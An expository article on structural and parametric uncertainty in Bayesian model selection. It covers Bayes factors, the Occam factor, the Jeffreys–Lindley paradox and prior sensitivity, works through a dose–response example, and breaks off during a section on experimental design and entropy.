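# Structural and Parametric Uncertainty in Model Selection

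## Uncertainty about a model's form and uncertainty about its parameters

A scientific model consists of an equation relating what an experimenter sets to what they measure, together with an account of random error. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which equation is right, while parametric uncertainty is uncertainty about the unknown numbers in an equation, assuming that equation is right.

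Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, give an example from biochemistry. A drug slows an enzyme down, either by competing with the molecule the enzyme acts on or by attaching somewhere else on the enzyme. Each mechanism has its own equation, with parameters that must be estimated from measurements, such as the maximum rate of the reaction. Both equations may fit the first measurements equally well. A very precise estimate of the maximum rate under either equation would then not show where the drug attaches. Adding a large amount of the molecule the enzyme acts on would help, because the two equations then predict different rates.

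The main tools for handling both kinds of uncertainty together are Bayesian methods, which express uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as data arrive.

### A dose and its effect

Suppose a drug has a measurable effect y at a dose x, where x runs from 0 (no drug) to 1 (the full dose). Two equations are in play:

- linear family: y = s·x + noise
- quadratic family: y = s·x² + noise

In both, s is the effect at full dose. The noise is the random error of a single measurement, and it follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Variance, a measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.

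Each equation defines a model family, a set of models that share that equation and the same description of the noise and differ only in the value of the unknown parameter s. Setting s to 10 selects a single model, which assigns a definite probability to every possible measurement.

The prior is the set of probabilities an investigator assigns before seeing the data. Here each family has prior probability 1/2. Within each family, s has a normal prior with mean 10 and variance 4, which puts about 95% of the probability between 6 and 14.

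Now suppose a measurement at full dose gives y = 12. The likelihood of a value of s is the probability of that measurement under the model with that value. It peaks at s = 12 and falls away on either side. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the product so that the probabilities add up to one. With normal distributions, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the measurement, each weighted by one over its variance. The prior has weight 1/4 and the measurement has weight 1, so the posterior mean is (10 × 1/4 + 12 × 1) ÷ (5/4) = 11.6, and the posterior variance is 1 ÷ (5/4) = 0.8.

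A family's predictive distribution is its prediction for a measurement, averaged over all parameter values weighted by probability. Before any data, the prediction at dose x is normal for both families, with mean 10x and variance 1 + 4x² for the linear family and mean 10x² and variance 1 + 4x⁴ for the quadratic family. At full dose the two predictions are identical.

### One unknown with two parts

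Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, uses a notation, already found in work from 1987, that makes the relation between the two uncertainties plain. A model M is a pair:

M = (S, θ)

S stands for the structural assumptions, such as the shape of a dose–response curve or the distribution of the errors. θ (theta) stands for the parameters, "whose meaning is specific to the chosen structure". What an investigator knows about the whole model after seeing the data then splits into two factors, with the upright bar read as "given":

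p(S, θ | data) = p(S | data) · p(θ | data, S)

The first factor is structural uncertainty and the second is parametric uncertainty. They can behave quite differently under the same data. The full-dose reading of 12 cut the variance of s from 4 to 0.8, so the second factor narrowed a good deal. The first factor did not move at all. Both families had given that reading the same probability, so each keeps its 1/2. (In general the data shift the odds between two families by the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that the families gave to the data.)

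Draper observed that statisticians routinely acknowledge the second factor and much less often the first.

### Where the line falls

Nothing in the notation settles what belongs in S and what in θ. Draper remarks in passing that one can often write the same model in more than one way, and the dose example shows how. Both families are cases of

y = s·x^p + noise

with p = 1 for the linear family and p = 2 for the quadratic. "Which family?" has become "what is p?", and a structural question now looks like a parametric one.

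Scientists often make this move in practice. *Mathematical modelling and uncertainty quantification for analysis of biphasic coral reef recovery* (2024) starts from Richards' growth model rather than choosing between two standard growth curves, the logistic and the Gompertz. Richards' model has an extra parameter γ, which gives the logistic curve at γ = 1 and the Gompertz curve as γ approaches 0. Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, defines the general operation, called model expansion. A larger model expands a base model if fixing the added parameter at one particular value gives the base model back. The candidate families don't need to share a formula. *Bayesian Inference* (2010) treats the family's label as the first component of the parameter, so that the unknown is "which family, and which values within it".

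The rewriting can change the problem, however, depending on the prior. A prior that puts probability 1/2 on p = 1 and 1/2 on p = 2 reproduces the two-family problem exactly. A smooth prior that spreads p between, say, 0.5 and 3 gives zero probability to p being exactly 1, so "is the response linear?" becomes a question of how close p is to 1. *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018) makes the general point that a smaller and a larger model amount to two different priors on one larger set of distributions.

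So the distinction is not a deep mathematical one. It survives because of what happens when people try to do without it.

Draper prefers continuous expansion where it is available, but concedes that some departures from a given structure are discrete. Suppose the linear law would apply if one drug molecule acts alone, and the quadratic law if two must act together. An exponent of 1.5 may then fit the data well but describe neither mechanism.

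A parameter's meaning can also change from one family to the next. This doesn't happen in the dose example, because s is the effect at full dose in both families. If the dose were measured in milligrams instead, s would be an effect per milligram in one family and per squared milligram in the other, and a single prior for both would make no sense. Draper gives the example of Darwin's measurements of the difference in height between cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants, which Ronald Fisher analysed in 1935 assuming normal errors. In 1962 George Box and George Tiao put the normal distribution inside a wider set, indexed by one number, that also includes flatter and more sharply peaked curves. All the curves in the set are symmetric, so "the typical difference in height" means the same thing for each. Draper notes that the comparison would have become problematic if Box and Tiao had included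 asymmetric curves. Predictions don't have this problem, because a future measurement is the same quantity whichever family is right.

The last and largest obstacle is that nobody has listed all the possible forms. If the drug's effect rises and then falls at high doses, no value of p will reproduce it. Draper shows that a complete list would be hopeless even for a sequence of ten yes-or-no outcomes. The set of all possible probability models for that sequence has 1,023 dimensions, while the usual assumption of independent outcomes with a constant chance of "yes" restricts it to a one-dimensional subset. Each further outcome roughly doubles the number of dimensions but adds only one observation. Investigators therefore have to give almost every model a prior probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. The two probabilities of one half in the dose example assume that one of the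 two listed forms is true. Yuh and colleagues give the same warning about the probabilities their system computes for its current pool of equations. When the true process lies outside every listed family, the problem is called misspecification.

### Noise, and questions that the data cannot answer

Random noise differs from both uncertainties. Before any data are collected, the predictive variance at full dose is 5, of which 4 comes from not knowing s and 1 from noise. Repeated measurements reduce the part that comes from not knowing s, but the noise variance of 1 remains in every new measurement, even for someone who knows the equation and the exact value of s. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) states the general rule that the variance of a future measurement is the average noise variance plus the variance, across plausible parameter values, of the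 model's predicted mean.

But what counts as noise depends partly on the model. The roll of a die is random to an observer who tracks only the faces, but in principle predictable from a detailed enough account of the throw. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a pendulum. Uncertainty about its starting angle comes from ignorance if the angle is fixed and a better sensor could measure it, but from randomness if a hand releases the pendulum a little differently each time.

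More data can also fail to help for a reason that has nothing to do with noise. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, call a model identifiable, for a given experiment, when different parameter values always lead to different probability distributions for the data. If two values lead to the same distribution, no quantity of data from that experiment can choose between them. Parameters are structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would pin them down, and practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand pin them down well enough. ("Structural" refers here to the equation of one family, not to a choice among families.)

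In a model of cell growth from Liu, Maini and Baker (2025), *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*, cells divide at a rate r and die at a rate δ, and crowding makes the population level off at a density that depends on a capacity K. The population follows exactly the same curve with r = 0.45 per hour, δ = 0.15 per hour and K = 3,900 cells per square millimetre as it does with r = 0.30, no deaths and K = 2,600. Counting cells more often or more accurately therefore cannot show whether any are dying.

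The expanded dose equation has this weakness too. At full dose, x^p equals 1 whatever p is, so full-dose measurements carry no information about p. At half dose, s = 10 with p = 1 and s = 20 with p = 2 both give a mean effect of 5. With measurements at both doses, the full-dose ones determine s and the half-dose ones then determine p. Half-dose measurements alone would determine s within either of the original families, but not once p is unknown. Cademartori argues that expansion tends to weaken identifiability in general. The mathematical result behind this concerns bounds, which may be loose, so it describes a tendency that may not hold for every model.

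Whole mechanisms can be indistinguishable in the same way. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, compares two accounts of Gregor Mendel's pea plants. In one, the plants inherit seed shape and seed colour by Mendel's rules. In the other, nothing is inherited, and two weighted coins, one for shape and one for colour, each give the dominant trait with probability 3/4. Both accounts give the four kinds of seed in the ratio 9:3:3:1 for the second generation of Mendel's cross, so even a million more plants from that cross would not distinguish them. Crossing the hybrids with plants that carry only the recessive factors would, because Mendel's rules then give the four kinds in equal numbers, while the coins still give 9:3:3:1. McCormick calls the general condition "structural identification uncertainty" and stresses that resolving it requires a different kind of data.

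The distinction between the two uncertainties is also unclear when several sets of parameter values fit equally well but represent different biological hypotheses. Liu and colleagues suggest treating these sets as rival models and designing an experiment to tell them apart.

### Names for the kinds of uncertainty

The terminology in recent taxonomies is still unsettled, but the most common terms are aleatoric, for randomness that the analysis treats as irreducible, and epistemic, for lack of knowledge. Structural and parametric uncertainty are both epistemic in this scheme. Haußmann and colleagues separate them by source: parameter uncertainty that comes from limited data shrinks as data accumulate, whereas the error from a wrong equation persists until someone changes the assumptions or widens the set of candidate models.

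*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) uses "parametric" and "structural" to describe where an uncertainty enters a model, and "aleatory" and "epistemic" to describe its nature. One parameter can therefore have several kinds of uncertainty. For example, uncertainty about the price of natural gas is aleatory because the price fluctuates by chance, and epistemic because it also depends on reserves that nobody has yet discovered.

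"Model-form uncertainty" is usually a synonym for structural uncertainty. Zhang and Shields (2017), in *The effect of prior probabilities on quantification and propagation of imprecise probabilities*, use it this way and list it with parameter uncertainty as one of two kinds of epistemic uncertainty. But *Opportunities for Hybrid Modeling Approaches in Energy Systems optimization* (2025) equates it with epistemic uncertainty as a whole. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, places it outside the epistemic category, under "ontological" uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the variables, categories and candidate models are adequate at all. Fauriat's main point, that whatever an analysis leaves out has no effect on its error bars, is a good one. But the classification merges two situations that call for different treatment, because Bayes' rule can be used to weigh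 the model families on a list but not to judge whether the list is long enough.

| What is unknown | Usual names | In the dose example |
|---|---|---|
| The random error of the next measurement | Aleatoric uncertainty, noise | Scatter with variance 1 |
| The parameter values, given a family | Parametric uncertainty (epistemic) | The value of s |
| Which listed family is right | Structural or model-form uncertainty (epistemic) | Linear or quadratic |
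| Whether any listed family is right | Structural or ontological uncertainty | An effect that climbs and then falls |

Sale and colleagues write that structural uncertainty cannot be resolved within any single model or with more data. That is fair for the last row of the table, as long as nobody proposes a new family. It is too strong for the row above, because measurements at half dose would soon favour one of the two families.

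### Choosing a family and forgetting the choice

Problems arise in practice when an analyst uses the data to pick one family and then proceeds as if that family had been certain from the start. After the full-dose reading of 12, an analyst who adopts the linear family will estimate the mean effect at half dose as 5.8, with a standard deviation of 0.45. That standard deviation correctly describes the uncertainty about s, but the quadratic family, which the reading supports equally well, puts the mean effect at 2.9, more than six of those standard deviations away.

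The analyst has kept the factor p(θ | data, S) but replaced the other factor, p(S | data), with certainty about one favourite structure, S*. Draper argues that the resulting error bars will often, but not always, be too narrow. Box and Tiao allowed more structural possibilities than Fisher had, and an analysis like theirs can end with less uncertainty about the difference in height.

Draper reports simulations, published by Adams in 1991, that show how large the error can be. Adams generated data sets in which the outcome had no relation to any of the 5 to 30 candidate predictors. He then applied 114 strategies for building a regression equation, which variously selected predictors, transformed variables and discarded outliers. For each final equation he computed the p-value, the probability of a fit at least that good if no relation existed, without accounting for the search that had produced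 the equation. Because there was no relation, the p-values should have averaged 0.5. The average was below 0.01 for every strategy that selected its predictors by one of two standard automatic methods, and well below 0.001 for the most opportunistic strategies. Statisticians still have to warn about this error. *Model Selection via Focused Information Criteria for Complex Data* (2026) tells ecologists that ignoring the selection step makes p-values too small and confidence intervals too narrow.

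## 1921 to 1957: giving a whole family of models a probability

An analyst who wants to keep the factor p(S | data), instead of treating a favourite family as certain, has to give each family a probability before seeing the data. Laplace and his successors had long assigned probabilities to the values of a parameter. Assigning them to whole laws came later, first as an answer to a puzzle about induction.

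### Why a general law could never become probable

The philosopher C. D. Broad set out the puzzle in 1918. Suppose a class has n members, and an investigator who knows nothing about them treats every possible number of members with some property, from 0 to n, as equally probable. The investigator examines m members and finds the property in every one. Bayes' rule then gives the law "all n members have it" a probability of

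(m + 1) / (n + 1)

If an investigator examines a thousand crows from a population of a million and all are black, the law "all crows are black" has a probability of only about one in a thousand. Yet the same assumptions give a probability of 1,001/1,002 that the next crow will be black. The law remains very improbable until the investigator has examined a large share of the population.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces the solution to Dorothy Wrinch, a mathematician, and Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist, who published three papers on the subject between 1919 and 1923. Jeffreys later called Broad's result "preposterous", since scientists plainly become confident of laws from small samples. He and Wrinch attributed the result to the prior. Treating every number from 0 to n as equally probable gives "all of them" a prior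 probability of only 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero as the class grows.

A continuous prior gives positive probability only to intervals, so any exact parameter value has a probability of zero, both before and after seeing the data. With a smooth prior on the exponent p in the expanded dose equation, the probability that p is exactly 1 therefore remains zero, however tightly the posterior concentrates around 1.

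Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed giving the law itself a positive prior probability that doesn't depend on the size of the class. Their 1921 paper also put Bayes' rule into a form that was new at the time. The odds on a law (its probability divided by the probability that it is false) change as follows when a new fact comes in:

odds after = odds before × P(fact | law) / P(fact | not the law)

This leaves the question of which laws deserve a positive probability, and how much. An endless list of laws can share it out, provided that the amounts shrink fast enough to add up to one, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. Wrinch and Jeffreys wanted simpler laws to have the larger shares, and suggested measuring simplicity by counting adjustable parameters. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, quote Harold Jeffreys's admission in 1939 that he did not know whether anyone would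 ever state this "simplicity postulate" precisely enough to yield exact probabilities. (Jefferys and Jeffreys are different people, whose names differ by the order of two letters.)

### Haldane's primroses and Jeffreys's tests

The first worked example came from genetics. In a paper presented in Cambridge in December 1931, J. B. S. Haldane considered the Chinese primrose, which has twelve pairs of chromosomes. Two genes chosen at random lie on different chromosomes with probability 11/12. In that case, on average, half the offspring of a suitable cross should be "cross-overs", which show a new combination of the two traits. With probability 1/12 the genes share a chromosome, and the cross-over rate can then be anything from 0 to 0.5. Haldane spread this 1/12 probability evenly over that range.

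Suppose 160 of 400 seedlings are cross-overs. If the rate is exactly 0.5, the probability of that number is about 0.000013. If the genes share a chromosome, the probability, averaged over all rates from 0 to 0.5, is about 0.005, some 386 times as large. The prior odds were 11 to 1 against a shared chromosome, so the odds become about 35 to 1 in favour, a probability of 0.972. Haldane then combined the estimates from the two cases, 0.4 and 0.5, into a weighted average of 0.4028. Etz and Wagenmakers believe this was the first concrete use of model averaging.

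Little in this prior is arbitrary. Both the lump of probability at 0.5 and the even spread below it come from what geneticists knew about chromosomes. Haldane also treated a case closer to Broad's, in which a sample of n contains no member with some property. Put a prior probability k on the property's rate being exactly zero and spread the rest evenly from 0 to 1. The probability that the rate is zero becomes

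(n + 1)k / (nk + 1)

With k = 0.01 and a sample of 1,000, this is 0.91. As n grows, it approaches 1 for any positive k, but it stays at zero if k is zero.

Jeffreys turned the idea into a general method in 1935. He used one test to assess whether two populations contain the same proportion of members with some property. He gave a probability of one half to "the proportions are equal" and spread the other half evenly over all pairs of unequal proportions. The test produced a number, later written K, by which the data multiply the odds. *Theory of Probability* (1939) developed the method at length, and decades later Jeffreys still named the significance test as his main contribution to statistics. I. J. Good named K the "Bayes factor" in 1958 and credited Alan Turing with calling it the "factor".

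It is uncertain how much Jeffreys owed to Haldane. Both worked in Cambridge until 1932, and Jeffreys recalled knowing Haldane very well. Jeffreys did not mention Haldane in his 1935 paper, but in a footnote to his 1939 book he acknowledged that Haldane had already used the concentration of probability on which the tests depend. Haldane used the calculation to estimate the cross-over rate, while Jeffreys wanted to know which theory was right.

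### The marginal likelihood and the Bayes factor

The general calculation takes only a few lines in the notation of Draper's pair, M = (S, θ). Bayes' rule gives the joint posterior as

p(S, θ | data) = p(data | θ, S) · p(θ | S) · p(S) / p(data)

Adding this up over all values of θ leaves the probability of the family:

p(S | data) = p(S) · p(data | S) / p(data)

where p(data | S) = ∫ p(data | θ, S) · p(θ | S) dθ

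The integral is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. It is the average of the likelihood over all the parameter values in the family, each weighted by its prior probability. Dividing the result for one family by the result for another cancels p(data):

p(S₁ | data) / p(S₂ | data) = [p(S₁) / p(S₂)] × [p(data | S₁) / p(data | S₂)]

The last ratio is the Bayes factor. Haldane's 386 is one, and so is Jeffreys's K.

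MacKay (1992) points out in *Bayesian Interpolation* that the marginal likelihood already appears in ordinary estimation, as the constant that makes the posterior for θ add up to one. People usually ignore it because it doesn't affect the estimate.

The marginal likelihood also has a reading in terms of prediction, which Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, traces back at least to work by Philip Dawid in 1984. For observations y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on,

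p(data | S) = p(y₁ | S) · p(y₂ | y₁, S) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, S) · …

Each factor is the probability of one observation under the family, after updating the family's parameters on the earlier observations. The Bayes factor therefore compares how well two families predict each observation from the ones before it.

### Two readings in the dose example

Suppose the dose example starts again with probability 1/2 on each family and s normal with mean 10 and variance 4, but the reading at full dose is 10 instead of 12. Under both families, the predictive distribution for the reading was normal with mean 10 and variance 5, so the reading has the same probability under each and the Bayes factor is 1. After the reading, s has mean 10 and variance 0.8 in both families.

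The next reading is at half dose. The linear family predicts a mean of 0.5 × 10 = 5 with a variance of 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.2. The quadratic family predicts a mean of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 with a variance of 1 + 0.0625 × 0.8 = 1.05. The reading turns out to be 4.6.

| | Linear family | Quadratic family |
|---|---|---|
| Probability density of the reading 10 at full dose | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Prediction for half dose | mean 5, variance 1.2 | mean 2.5, variance 1.05 |
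| Probability density of the reading 4.6 at half dose | 0.341 | 0.048 |
| s after both readings | mean 9.87, variance 0.67 | mean 10.4, variance 0.76 |
| Probability of the family after both readings | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The Bayes factor for the linear family is 0.341 ÷ 0.048, or about 7.1. With equal prior probabilities, the family's posterior probability is 7.1 ÷ 8.1, or about 0.88.

As in the earlier example, the reading at full dose reduced the uncertainty in s but did not change the odds between the families. The reading at half dose moved the odds from even to 7 to 1 and reduced the variance of s only slightly. An experimenter could have foreseen much of this from the predictive distributions, and the design of experiments starts from this kind of forecast.

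### The Occam factor

A larger family always fits the data at least as well as any smaller family inside it. Jefferys and Berger illustrate this with Jeffreys's example of the law of falling bodies, where adding a cubic term to Galileo's quadratic law cannot worsen the best fit. If investigators compared families by their best fits, they would always choose the most elaborate one.

The marginal likelihood behaves differently because it is an average. Jeffreys explained why in 1936, using the example of a measured difference about one standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) from zero. Such a result is expected if there is no real difference, but if there is a real difference that could have been anywhere in a wide range, it is "a remarkable coincidence" that it fell so close to zero.

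MacKay put this into a formula. Suppose that a family has one parameter, with a prior spread evenly over a range of width W, and that the data narrow it to a range of width w. The likelihood is high over the narrow range and negligible elsewhere, so its average over the whole prior is roughly

marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × (w / W)

The ratio w/W is called the Occam factor, after William of Ockham's principle that explanations should be no more complicated than necessary. MacKay suggests thinking of the family as W/w separate submodels, only one of which remains plausible given the data. The more prior probability the family places on parameter values that the data rule out, the lower the probability of the family as a whole.

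For the first dose reading, the best single model in either family has s = 10 and gives the reading a density of 0.399. Either family as a whole gives it a density of 0.178, which is 0.45 times as much. The ratio of the posterior standard deviation of s to the prior one is also 0.45. The linear and quadratic families have almost the same Occam factor, so it has little effect on the comparison between them. The two readings are 7.5 times as probable under the best linear model as under the best quadratic model, and including the Occam factors changes that ratio to 7.1.

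In another example from Jefferys and Berger, the result depends almost entirely on the Occam factor. By the 1920s astronomers knew that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun was advancing by 41.6 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory explained, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Einstein's general relativity predicts 42.9, with no adjustable parameters. Defenders of Newton could adjust several quantities, including the mass of an undiscovered planet, the flattening of the Sun and the exponent in the law of gravity. Jefferys and Berger represent the advance that a "fudged" Newtonian theory might produce by a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 50. Such a theory can match 41.6 exactly, which Einstein's cannot, but it could also have matched almost any other figure, so the Bayes factor is 28.6 to 1 in favour of Einstein.

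This penalty is separate from the simplicity postulate, because it applies even when all the families have the same prior probability. It depends on how much the data constrain each parameter, not just on the number of parameters. A parameter that the data barely constrain has w close to W and adds almost no penalty.

The prior probabilities of the families still matter, however. MacKay takes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which predicts exactly the data that occurred and so has an enormous marginal likelihood. It is one of an immense class of similar hypotheses, one for every possible data set, so each deserves only a tiny prior probability. Only that tiny prior keeps the Sure Thing hypothesis from ranking first in every comparison.

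### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Jeffreys's tests often agree with ordinary significance tests, but they can contradict them. Lindley's *A Statistical Paradox* (1957) made this conflict famous.

Take n measurements with noise of variance 1. The null hypothesis is that their true mean is exactly 0. The alternative is that the mean is unknown, with a normal prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of τ (tau). Let z be the observed mean divided by its standard error, 1/√n. The usual test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if z is beyond 1.96 in either direction. For the Bayes factor, note that the observed mean has variance 1/n under the null hypothesis and τ² + 1/n under the alternative. Dividing one normal density by the other gives the Bayes factor in favour of the null:

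B = √(1 + nτ²) × exp[−(z²/2) × nτ² / (1 + nτ²)]

If z stays at 1.96 as n grows, the exponential settles at about 0.15 while the square root increases without limit, so B does too. Robert (2013) calculates in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* that, with τ = 1 and equal prior probabilities, the null hypothesis reaches a posterior probability of 95% at n = 16,818, although the same data reject it at the 5% level.

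The observed mean in that case is only 0.015. A mean that far from zero is mildly surprising under the null hypothesis, but a mean that close to zero is much more surprising under the alternative, which allowed means of 1 or 2 in either direction. The significance test does not measure how surprising the data are under the alternative.

Lindley's table, for a prior spread evenly over an interval, shows how slowly the conflict develops as the sample grows. With z at 1.96 and a prior probability of one half, the null hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.16 at 10 measurements, 0.37 at 100, 0.50 at 300 and 0.95 at about 100,000. Jeffreys had noticed the effect in 1939 but expected opposite conclusions to be very rare. Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, argues that they are common in fields where data sets have millions of observations.

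Robert points out that holding z fixed while n grows is artificial. If the null hypothesis is false, z increases roughly in proportion to √n, and both methods eventually reject it. If it is true, z keeps scattering around zero. A test at the 5% level still rejects a true hypothesis one time in twenty however large the sample, while the Bayes factor tends to favour it more and more strongly. The paradox therefore seems more damaging to a fixed 5% threshold than to Bayes factors. Lindley reached much the same conclusion, that the 5% level means different things in small and large samples.

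### The width of the prior

Later in 1957, M. S. Bartlett pointed out a more serious difficulty for Bayesian model comparison in a short comment. Lindley had left the length of the interval out of the formula. With the length restored, the result depends on how wide the prior is, and an infinitely wide prior gives what Bartlett called "the silly answer", a probability of 1 for the null hypothesis whatever the data.

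The formula for B shows the effect. Here are its values for 100 measurements with an observed mean of 0.196, so that z = 1.96:

| Standard deviation of the prior, τ | Bayes factor for the null | Probability of the null | Estimated mean if the null is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 14.7 | 0.94 | 0.196 |
| 100 | 146 | 0.99 | 0.196 |

The choice among these priors makes almost no practical difference to an estimate of the mean, but it can change the answer to whether the mean is zero from inconclusive to nearly certain. A wide prior is almost flat where the likelihood is high, so its height there cancels out in estimation. The height still matters in a model comparison. A prior ten times as wide is a tenth as high near 0.196, which reduces the alternative's marginal likelihood to about a tenth of its previous value.

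Cousins (2013) remarks in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* that this can surprise people used to Bayesian estimation, where the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate. The Bayes factors for τ = 1 and τ = 10 differ by a factor of about ten at both 100 and a million measurements. This difference matters when the comparison is close. It hardly matters with z = 5 instead of 1.96, because the odds against the null are then about 2,700 to 1 even at τ = 10.

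In the formula, n and τ² appear only as the product nτ², so making the prior ten times as wide has the same effect as taking a hundred times as many measurements with z unchanged. Robert treats the two effects as two interpretations of the same mathematics. Lovric objects that Lindley's paradox concerns more data and Bartlett's point concerns vaguer priors, and that solving one problem need not solve the other. Lovric's distinction is useful in practice because the number of measurements is a fact about the experiment, whereas the analyst chooses the width of the prior, sometimes just by accepting a default setting.

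The dose example is less vulnerable, because s means the same thing in both families and has the same prior. Making that prior arbitrarily wide in both families only changes the Bayes factor from 7.1 to 6.9. But if an analyst raises the prior standard deviation of s from 2 to 20 in the linear family alone, the Bayes factor drops to 0.78, and the probability of the linear family drops from 0.88 to 0.44. The estimate of s in the linear family barely changes, from 9.87 to 9.84.

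Mattei shows the effect on real data, predicting daily ozone levels in New York from wind speed, temperature and solar radiation. There are eight candidate families, one for each subset of the three variables. As the prior on the coefficients becomes very wide, the analysis rejects all three variables as useless.

### Objections and replies

Some critics see this sensitivity as a limit of the whole approach. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) presents Lindley's paradox as a case where the Bayesian method is applied outside the conditions in which it is useful.

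Defenders answer that the prior is part of the hypothesis. MacKay defines two models with the same equation but different priors on the parameters as different models. "The mean is probably within 2 of zero" and "the mean is probably within 20 of zero" lead to different predictions, and an observed mean of 0.196 counts against the vaguer one. Robert adds that someone who is completely undecided about the alternative should not choose it. The remedy is then to state an informative prior and defend it, as Haldane could with the chromosomes. The logic is hard to fault, but many investigators don't know enough to justify an informative prior. Cousins calls the choice of τ a difficult issue even in particle physics.

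Others rely on conventions. A "unit information" prior carries as much information as a single measurement, which means τ = 1 in the example above. Mattei finds that this prior and two other automatic choices all keep the ozone analysis well away from the region where every variable looks useless. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors that express complete indifference to the sample size, which makes the Bayes factor independent of n. The Bayesian information criterion, from 1978, is an approximation that needs no stated prior. A convention helps analysts agree, but it gives no reason to think that effects in a particular field are of the conventional size.

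An easier option is a sensitivity check, in which the analyst repeats the comparison over a range of priors and reports whether the conclusion changes. In the Mercury example, the odds for Einstein are about 200 to 1 at a width of 500 and still nearly 28 to 1 at a width of about 42, which is the most favourable to the Newtonian family. Einstein is therefore favoured whatever the width. For the 100 measurements with z = 1.96, the Bayes factor for the null is 14.7 at τ = 10 but 0.47 at τ ≈ 0.17, the width most favourable to the alternative. Here the conclusion depends on the prior, and the analyst should report that the data do not settle the matter. Because 0.47 is the lowest value the Bayes factor can take, no normal prior centred on zero can turn this "significant" result into odds of much more than 2 to 1 against the null.

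Lovric and Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attribute the paradox to the exact null hypothesis, which often stands in for a small range of values. Lovric would replace "the mean is 0" with "the mean is within δ of 0", where δ is the smallest effect that matters in practice. If z stays fixed as the sample grows, the observed mean eventually falls well inside that range, and the Bayes factor agrees with a significance test designed to detect negligible effects. This removes Lindley's conflict, but Bartlett's problem remains because the alternative still needs a prior over everything outside the range. Exact null hypotheses are also sometimes realistic. Lindley gave the example of genes on different chromosomes, and Cousins notes that physicists often believe a null hypothesis to a precision far finer than they can measure.

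Another reply is to update each family's prior on some of the data before comparing the families. In the prediction formula for the marginal likelihood, the early factors depend heavily on the prior and the later ones much less. Dropping the early factors leaves a score for how well a family predicts later data after training on earlier data. Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factors (1995) and the intrinsic Bayes factors of James Berger and Luis Pericchi (1996) use related ideas.

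Suppose the first 50 of the 100 measurements and the last 50 both have a mean of 0.196. If we use the first 50 only to update the prior on the mean, and calculate the Bayes factor for the null from the last 50, we get 0.54 with both τ = 1 and τ = 10. The tenfold disagreement disappears because the two priors lead to almost the same posterior after 50 measurements. The Bayes factor also now mildly favours the alternative instead of favouring the null.

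Which score is better depends on the question. Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that the marginal likelihood measures how likely a family's prior was to generate the data, and can be a poor guide to how well the family predicts new data after training. They show that the two can even be negatively correlated, which matters when choosing a neural network's architecture. A "conditional" marginal likelihood, which scores later data given earlier data, tracks predictive performance better, though they call it only a partial remedy.

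Mattei describes a result by Edwin Fong and Chris Holmes (2020) that relates the logarithm of the ordinary marginal likelihood to average scores for predicting left-out data, with training sets of every size, including zero. The prior has the most influence on the scores with little or no training data. Someone who wants to know if a theory, as stated in advance, predicted the data has reason to keep those scores, while someone who will use the family only after fitting it has reason to drop them. Dropping them requires setting some observations aside for training, and Mattei warns that methods which do this are computationally intensive and work badly when observations are few.

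## 1956 to 1975: experiments that tell families apart and experiments that measure parameters

A Bayes factor is calculated from data already collected, but experimenters can also consider beforehand what they are likely to learn from a measurement. Estimation experiments are designed to narrow parameter values, and discrimination experiments are designed to separate rival families. In the dose example, the full-dose reading was useful for narrowing s and the half-dose reading for separating the families. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, statisticians worked out much of the theory of both kinds of experiment and found that the two often require different measurements.

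Cochran (1972), in *Experiments for Non-Linear Functions*, reviews this work and gives an extreme case from toxicology. Two standard curves, the probit and the logit, relate the logarithm of a poison's dose to the proportion of animals it kills. The best way to estimate the dose that kills half the animals is to test every animal as close to that dose as possible. But the two curves are almost the same there and differ mainly in the tails. In 1967 Chambers and Cox worked out which three doses would best tell the curves apart. Their plan gave most of the animals a dose that should kill more than 99.6% of them. The experiment would need very many animals and would be poor at measuring the dose that kills half.

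### Lindley's measure of information

To compare experiments, one needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual choice is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for the theory of communication. For a list of possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. Two equally probable families have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. When the two dose readings raised the probability of the linear family to 0.88, the entropy fell to 0.37 nats. If one family is certain, the entropy is zero.

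For a continuous quantity, an integral replaces the sum, and a normal distribution with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πe·v). This entropy can be negative, and it changes if s is measured in different units. Only differences between entropies of the same quantity matter here, and those don't depend on the units.

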